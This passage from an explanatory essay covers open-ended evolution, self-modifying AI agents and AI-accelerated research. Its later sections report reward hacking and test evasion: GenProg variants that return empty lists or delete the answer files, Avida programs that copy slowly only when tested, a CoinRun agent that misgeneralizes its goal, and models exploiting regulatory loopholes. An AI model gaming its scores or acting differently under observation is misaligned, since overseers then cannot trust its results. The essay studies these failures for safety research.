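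Researchers disagree about whether the statistics measure the right thing. *Open-Ended Evolution* (Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, 2016) summarizes a workshop where several of them debated this. David Ackley objected that someone has to choose the components in advance, so the statistics can miss the most important innovations, in which existing individuals combine into a new kind, as cells did in animals. Simon Hickinbotham asked whether the statistics reduce a complex system to too simple a number. Channon himself called for evidence that people can see, because Geb's later behaviours are impossible to identify in practice. This last problem is serious for safety, because a rising statistic would show that a system was acquiring useful new parts but not what those parts did.

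At the same workshop, Nathaniel Virgo argued that open-endedness is a property of the fitness landscape (how fitness varies across all possible designs), not of the evolutionary process. On that view, a loop may need only a larger search space, a less trivial measure of fitness, a larger population, weaker selection and more computer time to become open-ended. If Virgo is right, the early systems levelled off because they were small and simple, and much of their apparent safety would disappear as computers improved.

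### Changing the goal and the course

Two lines of work outside artificial life tested parts of this idea more directly. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published an experiment in which simulated robots had to navigate a maze. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. The other, novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded them for finishing somewhere new. It scored each robot by its average distance from the nearest finishing points of other robots, including some stored from earlier in the run. Both versions used the same algorithm to mutate and combine the robots' neural networks.

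In the hard maze, the most direct route to the exit leads into a dead end. The search that rewarded closeness to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39 of 40. A robot stuck in the dead end scores well on distance, and any robot that turns back to look for another way scores worse at first. Novelty search stops rewarding the dead end once a few robots have been there. Its advantage depends on the maze limiting where robots can go. When the researchers removed part of the outer wall, robots could be rewarded for novelty by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search lost most of its advantage.

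POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, changes the problems as well as the solvers. It starts with a simulated two-legged walker on flat ground. The program repeatedly alters the courses by adding gaps, stumps and rough ground, and keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It trains a separate walker for each course and occasionally tests whether a walker from one course does better on another. Some walkers learned to cross courses that the same training method could not solve when applied to them directly. In some cases a walker had to leave its course, learn something on another and come back.

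POET also ran out of novelty, because only a handful of numbers described each course. In 2020 the researchers used a small neural network to generate the landscape, which allowed far more varied shapes. They also made the comparison of courses more general. The number of new courses that the system both created and solved leveled off in the original version but was still rising in the new version when the runs ended.

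None of these improvements came from a search that learned to edit its own rules. Lenski and colleagues changed the reward table, Lehman and Stanley changed the score, and the POET team changed the supply of problems and then the way the program described them. This counts against the idea that a loop levels off because its search rule is fixed. But people made those changes between runs, after noticing where the previous version had stopped. A system that could rewrite its own evaluator or generate its own problems might make such changes itself, so the experiments do not rule out a benefit from self-modification.

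### Is nature's loop fixed?

In 1988 Richard Lenski started the longest-running laboratory test of evolution, using twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, laboratory staff move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a small amount of glucose, which allows between six and seven generations a day. They regularly freeze samples so they can revive old bacteria and test them in competition with their descendants. The environment has barely changed, so the experiment is a good test of whether evolution under one constant standard stops.

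In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported that after 50,000 generations the bacteria were growing about 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition, and that fitness was still rising, though ever more slowly. They compared a curve that approaches a ceiling with a power-law curve, in which fitness grows as a small power of time and so slows down without ever reaching a limit. The power law fitted better. When they fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later results well, while the other curve predicted too little improvement. If the power were 0.1, for illustration, each doubling of fitness would eventually take about a thousand times as many generations as had gone before, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

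After more than 30,000 generations, one of the twelve populations also evolved a qualitatively new ability. It could eat citrate, which the liquid had always contained but which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. When researchers restarted evolution from frozen samples, the ability re-evolved more readily from later samples than from early ones, apparently because earlier mutations had made it easier to evolve. EQU evolved in a similar way in Avida. The result also shows that a real environment can contain an opportunity that organisms leave unused for more than a decade.

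The laboratory's daily routine is fixed, but how the bacteria produce variation can evolve. Six of the twelve populations evolved much higher mutation rates through damage to the genes that correct copying errors. In at least one, the rate later fell partway back. Natural selection can therefore change part of its own loop, as in the example of the bit string with its own flip rate. The fast-mutating populations gained fitness somewhat faster, but those that kept the normal rate also continued to improve, so in this experiment the change in the search rule sped up improvement but was not necessary for it.

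### Letting a language model propose the changes

Random mutation doesn't use any information about the problem. Each Avida population went through about 12 million variants, and more than half of the populations still failed to find a function that a programmer can write in 19 instructions. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, used a frozen language model instead of random mutation to propose variants.

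FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are collections of points with no three on a line. In this case, each point is a list of eight numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around from 2 to 0. Mathematicians want the largest possible cap set, and the best anyone had found contained 496 points. FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. The program was short enough for mathematicians to read, and they found symmetries in it that they could use.

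AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. It uses stronger models than FunSearch and can alter whole files of code rather than a single function. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three quarters and beat it in about a fifth. AlphaEvolve is also slightly less fixed than FunSearch, since it can evolve some of the instructions in the model's prompt along with the programs.

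DeepMind's experiments give some idea of where the novelty came from. On two of the problems, the researchers removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time. Results got worse when the model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes, so the loop contributed something that repeated sampling did not. Results also got worse when they used only a small model. FunSearch typically needed millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needed thousands, so a better source of proposals can save a great deal of search even when the loop barely changes.

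How much of the remaining credit belongs to the pretrained model and how much to the search loop is partly a matter of definition. The model was trained on a large amount of human mathematics and code, so a loop that uses it is far from closed. The model may suggest a trick that is old in one field and new in another. But no one had written down the 512-point cap set, so the model could not have recalled it. The loop found it by using the evaluator and archive to keep a series of partial improvements, most of which the model would have been unlikely to produce in one attempt.

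### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In 2026, much larger AI systems solved much harder problems. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent.

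The result shows what a large search with strong models can achieve, but neither the result nor the number of agents and the length of the run shows whether the loop was fixed. The agents' weights could have stayed frozen while they shared notes and partial proofs, with later agents working from better material under the same rules. Some training could also have happened during the run, or the agents could have revised the instructions that organized them. A run of less than four days makes large changes to the underlying model less likely, but it does not rule out smaller ones.

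It is also unclear how much of the central idea came from the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Humans openly guided the work on other results. Radar Digital reported that a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4, directed by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Google DeepMind posted the proof in December.

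Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well because a proof checker can reject every wrong answer, however many the agents produce. Few other goals can be checked as reliably. Each search also had a definite end, so these results don't show that a loop can keep producing novelty indefinitely. But a loop can become dangerous before it levels off, and where it levels off depends heavily on the model inside it. Developers can raise that point by putting a stronger model into the loop without changing its rules.

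## How much capability an editable loop adds

A few studies come close to comparing fixed and editable loops on equal terms. In these studies, how much editing helps depends heavily on the fixed loop used for comparison.

### A proved advantage from changing one number

The cleanest case comes from the search for a string of n ones. The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm works on one string in rounds:

1. It makes λ copies and flips the same number of random bits in each, about λ of them.
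2. It picks the copy with the most ones. This copy is usually worse than the original, but it may have corrected a zero.
3. It makes λ mixtures of that copy and the original. Each bit comes from the copy with probability 1/λ and otherwise from the original, which undoes most of the damage.
4. The best mixture replaces the original if it scores at least as high.

Suppose the string has 100 bits and one is still zero. With λ = 10, there is a 65% chance that at least one copy flips that zero. There is then a 33% chance that at least one mixture inherits the correction and none of the damage. A round therefore succeeds about 21% of the time and uses 20 evaluations, so the last bit takes about 94 evaluations on average, compared with 270 for the simple one-parent, one-child search.

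Ten copies would be wasteful early in the run, and no static λ suits both the beginning and the end. If d zeros remain, λ copies with λ flips each correct about λ²d/n zeros between them, so λ should be near √(n/d). A round takes about 2λ evaluations, and adding up 2√(n/d) for every d from n down to 1 gives about 4n, so the total time is proportional to n.

The self-adjusting version finds a suitable λ without this formula. It divides λ by a constant F after a successful round and multiplies λ by the fourth root of F after a failure. One success and four failures leave λ where it started, so λ settles at a value where about a fifth of rounds succeed. *Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Random Satisfiable 3-CNF Formulas* (2017) notes that λ then closely tracks its best value and the expected time is linear in n. *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015)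 proves that the self-adjusting version is faster than any static λ, and that no other way of updating the algorithm's parameters could do better than linear time.

The gain is small. With a well-chosen static λ, the algorithm already takes time of order n√log n, and √ln n is only about 3.7 for a string of a million bits. In one set-up in *Hyper-Parameter Tuning for the (1+(λ,λ)) GA* (2019), the self-adjusting version beat plain local search, which flips one bit at a time, only on strings of about 1,000 bits or more. According to *The 1/5-th Rule with Rollbacks* (2019), the self-adjusting rule may also behave badly on problems where a higher score is a poor sign of being closer to the best string.

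### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit far more than one number. Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite was worthwhile before making it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped that requirement and tested each rewrite on coding problems instead. They started with one simple agent, a frozen language model with a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each iteration has five steps:

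1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The program tests the child on 10 coding tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents on the main benchmark get a further 140.
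5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The main benchmark was SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can make requested changes to real open-source Python projects. Over 80 iterations, which took about two weeks, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The final agents could view particular lines of a file instead of the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one. Twice in the SWE-bench run, an agent that scored worse than its parent became an ancestor of the eventual best agent.

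Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts missing. The Polyglot scores below come from a 50-task subset.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes (fixed meta agent) | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

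With a fixed meta agent, the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench, so self-modification added 11. Removing the archive reduced the gain by 27 points. The archive and the rule for choosing parents are parts of the loop that the agents cannot edit, so in this system a well-designed fixed part mattered more than the ability to self-modify.

Part of the 11 points may come from having more usable candidates. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, against 32.5% with the fixed meta agent. Over 80 iterations, that is about 41 working agents instead of 26. A fixed loop could produce as many working agents by running longer, although Zhang and colleagues found that its gains tapered off quickly. The comparison is also noisy, since the gap between 38% and 28% on Polyglot is five tasks. Three runs of the full system on that benchmark averaged 40.7% with a standard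 deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues give no such figures for the reduced versions.

The rewritten code sometimes helped other models a great deal. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in the search, the starting agent scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the search had used o3-mini, and replacing it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 35.6% before the rewrites and 36.8% after. Putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original agent would therefore have raised the Polyglot score more than the entire search did.

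### Making the meta agent editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, getting better at the test should also make an agent better at self-modification, because both are coding tasks. This doesn't hold in other fields, since an agent that learns to judge research papers does not thereby learn to rewrite software. Hyperagents, a later system from some of the same researchers, avoids the problem by also making the meta agent, the part that makes the modifications, editable.

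Zhang and colleagues tested Hyperagents on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, which a standard learning algorithm then uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The researchers ran each method five times, with 100 iterations per run. The table gives median test scores, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

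| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents, editable meta agent | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions customized for these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

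The second and third rows give the most direct comparison between an editable and a fixed improver. Most of the paper review gap, from 0.0 to 0.710, could come from learning to submit answers in the required format. The starting agent scored zero because it did not use that format, so its score does not show that the model was unable to judge papers. Random guesses in the correct format would score about 0.5. An agent that failed the preliminary test in either field also received zeros for all remaining tasks in both, so a formatting error in paper review could also hold back progress on the robot tasks.

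The last row better shows what a good fixed procedure can do, because people rewrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed instructions to suit the two new tasks. The editable system's medians were still higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only five runs per method could easily have missed a modest advantage. The editable system also nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the customized one often found rewards that only made it stand tall.

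Editing the meta agent therefore did work that people would otherwise have had to do for each new field. This lets a system do more without supervision, but it is different from reaching a level of ability that a fixed procedure cannot reach. Being able to edit the meta agent brought no clear benefit on Polyglot, where the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions already suited the task. On the full benchmark, Hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267 and the Darwin Gödel Machine rose from 0.142 to 0.307.

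### Did the improver itself improve?

To test the improver separately from the agents it produces, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and moved them to the new task of grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They then froze the meta agent and gave it 50 iterations to produce a good grader. This is close to a swap test between an earlier and a later improver.

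| What the researchers transferred | Gain after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Evolved task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Evolved meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, even though it had evolved on unrelated tasks. This is good evidence that the system had become better at making improvements. The evolved meta agents had written themselves tools for tracking scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. One entry recorded that a change to the paper reviewer had overcorrected. The next version accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The next entry contained a proposal for specific rejection criteria.

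Part of the gain again comes from learning an output format, since the untrained grader started at zero for the same reason as before. The tools are also ordinary ones that a programmer could build into a fixed meta agent. A fixed loop with those tools would presumably keep most of the advantage, since the researchers froze the evolved meta agent before measuring it.

In a longer run of 200 iterations, with the meta agent free to keep changing, systems that started from the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640. Systems that started from scratch reached 0.610, and the difference was not significant. The transferred hyperagents produced a good grader sooner, but there is little sign that they could produce a much better one. A human-built grader scored 0.670. An evolved meta agent that was given this grader to work on raised its score to 0.700 and its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1%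 to 60.1%.

The model, tasks, evaluator and, in the main experiments, parent selection stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The benchmarks could hardly have shown such improvement, because their scores are capped at 1.0 and must eventually level off, however good the improver becomes.

### An evaluator that changes during the search

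In the Avida and POET experiments, people restarted evolution with new rewards or new kinds of problem. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) instead let a program change the evaluator during a single search.

One of their tasks was writing research papers, for which no automatic test exists. The search runs in stretches called epochs, and in each epoch one frozen AI reviewer scores all the paper-writing agents. Meanwhile, the meta agent produces rival reviewers, and the program tests them on papers that people have already accepted or rejected. When the epoch ends, a rival replaces the current reviewer if it agrees better with the human decisions. The program then deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer, so that it never mixes two standards. Later reviewers can also earn credit for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer accepted.

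The comparison system had the same kind of editable agents but a fixed reviewer. The system chose parents by a method from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as another approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal. Under this method, an agent's rating pools its own results with those of all its descendants. If an agent solved 3 of 10 tasks and its descendants solved 40 of 60, its rating is 43 out of 70, or 61%. The agent can therefore be chosen as a parent over one that solved more tasks itself but had weaker descendants.

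At nearly equal search cost, the changing evaluator produced writers whose papers a panel of four AI reviewers accepted more often.

| AI reviewer on the panel | Papers accepted, fixed evaluator | Papers accepted, changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's reviewer | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from Hyperagents | 12% | 43% |
| Reviewer from the comparison system | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen system | 10% | 29% |
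| Mean | 21.8% | 38.8% |

One of these judges came from the winning system, but excluding it changes the means only slightly, to 25.7% and 42.0%. The greater weakness is that only AIs judged the papers. For the same writer, one judge accepted 1% of papers and another accepted 64%, so acceptance depends at least as much on the judge as on the writing. A search that used about five times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) raised the mean only from 38.8% to 40.5%.

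The results were less favourable on mathematical proofs. The Red Queen system's best all-round agent averaged 3.73 points out of 7 and earned full credit on 45.0% of proofs, the same as the comparison system. A specialist found later in the search averaged 4.33 points and earned full credit on 48.3%. A prover that people designed for Olympiad problems had a lower average than the specialist, 4.07, but earned full credit on more proofs, 55.0%, because the specialist got more of its points from nearly complete proofs. The standard errors on the full-credit figures are about 6.5 percentage points, so the human design's lead is uncertain too.

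On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, executable tests already provide a reliable score. The Red Queen system added an evolving code reviewer as a second source of feedback. At equal cost, it was about level with the comparison system. After that, the comparison system found no better coder for the rest of its run, while the Red Queen system kept improving and ended up solving 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the comparison system.

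Some of that lead disappears when the underlying model does more reasoning. Iacob and colleagues ran both searches with GPT-6 Astra at its low-effort reasoning setting, where the unmodified model solves 68.8% of the tasks. At high effort, the unmodified model solves 83.0%, the Red Queen agent 85.7%, and the fixed-evaluator agent 82.1%. The Red Queen search therefore added 13 points at low effort but under 3 at high effort.

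Both systems in these experiments could edit their own meta agents, so the results show the value of better feedback, not of self-modification itself. The feedback changed, but the human decisions used to compare reviewers, the rule for replacing a reviewer and the software that ran the search stayed fixed.

### AI designers against human designers

Editable loops can speed up AI development only if AI systems at some point design agents better than people do. The American company Weco has reported one such case. Its research agent, AIDE, writes machine-learning programs by branching from promising earlier attempts. AI Engineer describes a newer system, AIDE², in which an outer loop rewrites AIDE and selects among the rewrites under fixed evaluation budgets. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco reported in July 2026 that this process produced a better agent in eight days than human experts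 had in two years of manual tuning.

The result is consistent with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where automated search found improvements to a coding agent. It is stronger in one way, because the human-built competitor had received much more work than a simple starting agent. But comparing eight days with two years accounts only for calendar time, not for how much computation the search used or how far the underlying models had advanced in the meantime. A swap test would also be needed to show that the system had become a better improver. AI Agent Store (2026) noted a week after the announcement that Weco had not yet released the code and materials needed to reproduce the result.

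Results were less impressive in a broader test. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build another agent for one of five fields: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, competitive programming, software engineering and work in a computer terminal. The coding agent could try the agent it built on practice tasks as often as time allowed, but a hidden set of tasks decided the final score. The new agent had to run on a specified, weaker model, so the coding agent could not score well just by being good at the tasks itself.

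The researchers tested 39 combinations of model and field three times each, and only five beat the human design's average score. Two of the five won narrowly. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.744 against 0.733 in mathematics, and 0.557 against 0.555 in competitive programming. The clearest wins were Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, with 0.783, and Claude Opus 4.7 in terminal work, with 0.393 against 0.326. The human designs for software engineering and terminal work were established agent frameworks. In the other three fields, the human design was only a minimal agent with standard prompts, but the models usually failed to beat it.

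Results also varied greatly from run to run. Sonnet's three science agents scored 0.565, 0.585 and 0.000. Some agents scored zero because they did not save partial answers and lost everything when time ran out. A third of the combinations had a standard deviation above 0.1, while no human design exceeded 0.053. This variation is a problem for a system that builds on its own work, since one bad edit can damage the agent that makes the next one. It also helps explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine did so badly without an archive to fall back on.

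The successful designs were simple. In mathematics and science, the best agents asked the model the same question several times in parallel with varied prompts, then took a majority vote. For software, they used a short loop with a few tools and a reminder to check the work before stopping. None of the best reasoning agents used the elaborate tree searches common in the research literature. Redesigning the software around a given model may therefore add little more capability, although it could help more on a new kind of task.

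The challenge has two limits as evidence about recursive improvement. First, a designer built an agent for someone else's tasks and never used it to build the next designer. Second, newer models have since come out. Opus 4.7 had already scored 0.393 in terminal work, up from 0.262 for Opus 4.6, while taking 46% less time. An ability that was unreliable in the models tested could become routine in their successors without any change to how people train them.

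### A laboratory as a self-improving loop

None of these experiments changed the language model itself. But a company that trains language models can use each one to help make the next, with people still involved. Chen and colleagues allow for such arrangements in their survey of 1,250 papers, which classifies systems by what they improve and by how much of the loop runs without people.

A company whose models gain the same amount every year is improving but not accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure acceleration directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

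METR's estimate of a doubled pace compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune theirs more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that the true figure could plausibly be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

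The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, and other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, an 80% share means that progress without AI assistance would run at about 1.2. If the new pace is 1.3, AI assistance contributes only about 0.24.

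Other figures from inside the company point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to estimate how eight times as much code would affect a researcher's total output. If the code is as good as before, output more than doubles in every model. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. Even if it is right, doubling a researcher's output would not necessarily double progress, because experiments still have to wait for computers.

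Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The company's public account had also been more cautious than its private one. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

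A doubled pace is the best available evidence of acceleration, but it is a single change in speed. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, four years will bring eight years' worth of progress. If it doubles again each year, the same four years will bring 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 years' worth. Only the second case would mean that better models keep producing larger speed-ups, and it will take several more measurements to tell the two apart. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but METR's evidence comes largely from well-defined tasks with clear answers.

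People still direct much of the work. A researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026) points out that humans decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and that developers have to check what it writes because it is not good enough at judging its own results. By that description, the laboratory is an editable loop in which people control the evaluator, while the AI writes code and runs experiments for the next model.

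## How agents found by fixed search behave outside their training conditions

Reward hacking, in which a system exploits the score as written, is easy to confuse with goal misgeneralization, in which a system carries a wrong aim from training into new conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish them by whether the misbehaving system scores well, as in reward hacking, or badly, as in goal misgeneralization. Designers can fix reward hacking by rewriting the score, but goal misgeneralization requires different training situations.

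Neither failure proves that a system has an aim of its own. Sometimes the only fault is a badly written score, and sometimes the system has learned a habit, a response that was rewarded in training and that a familiar cue triggers again. A lasting aim would be more worrying because the system would seek the same result in unrelated situations, using whatever means were available in each.

### Unintended solutions in digital evolution

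Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures have encountered reward hacking for decades, but they usually treated it as a nuisance and left it out of their papers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts from researchers in the field.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of connected blocks. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each one on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that gained speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims had to let each creature use up the potential energy of its starting position before he began scoring.

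GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, mutates a program and favours versions that pass more tests. In one trial, the faulty program was supposed to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. A version evolved that always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as in order. In another trial, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, and the tests then gave it and all its competitors a perfect score.

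Charles Ofria, one of the researchers behind the Avida experiments, wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting any faster at copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds in the main population stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs, but some programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population.

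These programs had no plan and no concept of a test, though people would probably call a language model deceptive if it behaved like this. Ofria's rule removed the fast copiers that also copied quickly in the test, so the fast copiers that survived were those that copied slowly there. A fixed loop can therefore produce a system that behaves differently under testing without intending to hide anything.

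The published stories are the best of 90 submissions, so they don't show how often such failures occur. Still, Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the intended and actual score is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. In most of these cases, researchers noticed the fault and corrected the score or the simulator.

Another of the stories is partly an example of goal misgeneralization. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They changed which objects were edible every generation so that networks could not inherit the answer. Evolution produced networks that scored very well with almost no internal connections, and most ignored what the objects looked like. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever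 had just earned a reward. The score correctly rewarded eating food and avoiding poison, but the order of presentation was flawed, and the researchers fixed the problem by randomizing it.

### An agent that ran past the coin

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments designed to demonstrate goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, a simple video game, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for getting the coin. The researchers trained a neural network on many different levels, but always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

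"Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score during training, so this is the same problem as the maze with red doors, but in a working system. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, so an observer who didn't know what the designers intended could not call either choice a mistake.

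It is harder to say whether the CoinRun agent had an aim. The researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable to see whether the agent was trying to reach the wall or just moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the coin, which looks more like two habits than a single aim. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate a learned optimizer.

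Later work also shows that people can easily misread such a test. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A program that moved right and jumped at random, without looking at the screen, collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path. The agent's score is therefore little evidence that it had partly learned the intended goal, since the difference of a few points could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

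The fault was easy to correct once people knew about it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in testing. Neither fix changed the learning algorithm or the reward. But the researchers knew which feature to vary because they had created the ambiguity themselves. In a richer environment, designers would have to guess which of many coincidences a system had relied on.

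### Problems that do not depend on the method of search

Evolution produced the creatures and GenProg's repairs, while gradient-based training produced the CoinRun agent. Lehman (2019) argues in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* that the two methods share the main safety problems. He applies five problems from a 2016 list about machine learning in general to an office-cleaning robot with an evolved controller.

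| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase on its way to a mess |
| Reward hacking | Make new messes so that it can earn points for cleaning them |
| Scalable oversight | Hide dirt under a rug, because the person scoring it only glances at the room |
| Safe exploration | Break a vase while it is still learning not to |
| Distributional shift | Behave badly in a situation that never came up in training |

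All five problems can arise under a fixed optimization loop. Lehman adds that safe exploration remains difficult even when the scoring function is perfect. A robot may have to break something to learn that breaking things is bad, and a random change to a safe controller may produce an unsafe one.

Lehman also explains why researchers in evolutionary robotics might underestimate these problems. Their simulated worlds usually contain only what the task needs, so a robot has nothing valuable to break. Researchers also often test a robot in the same situations where it evolved, which could never reveal a failure like the one in CoinRun. Lehman leaves open whether evolution adds hazards that gradient-based training lacks, especially in artificial worlds like Tierra that have no explicit score. Safety research that starts from a stated objective may not apply to agents from such worlds.

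### Learning to cheat during training

Language models are now trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and a program scores the results. The procedure is fixed, but the models can exploit a much wider range of scores than a falling tower of blocks could. In *Import AI 460*, Clark describes SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of which recreate real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or regulators closed a loophole. Models that trained in these simulations rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes, although nobody had told them to look for any. Clark finds this unsurprising, because the simulations mostly test how capable a model is. The models were optimizing skilfully for badly written scores, so the results don't show that they had a hidden aim.

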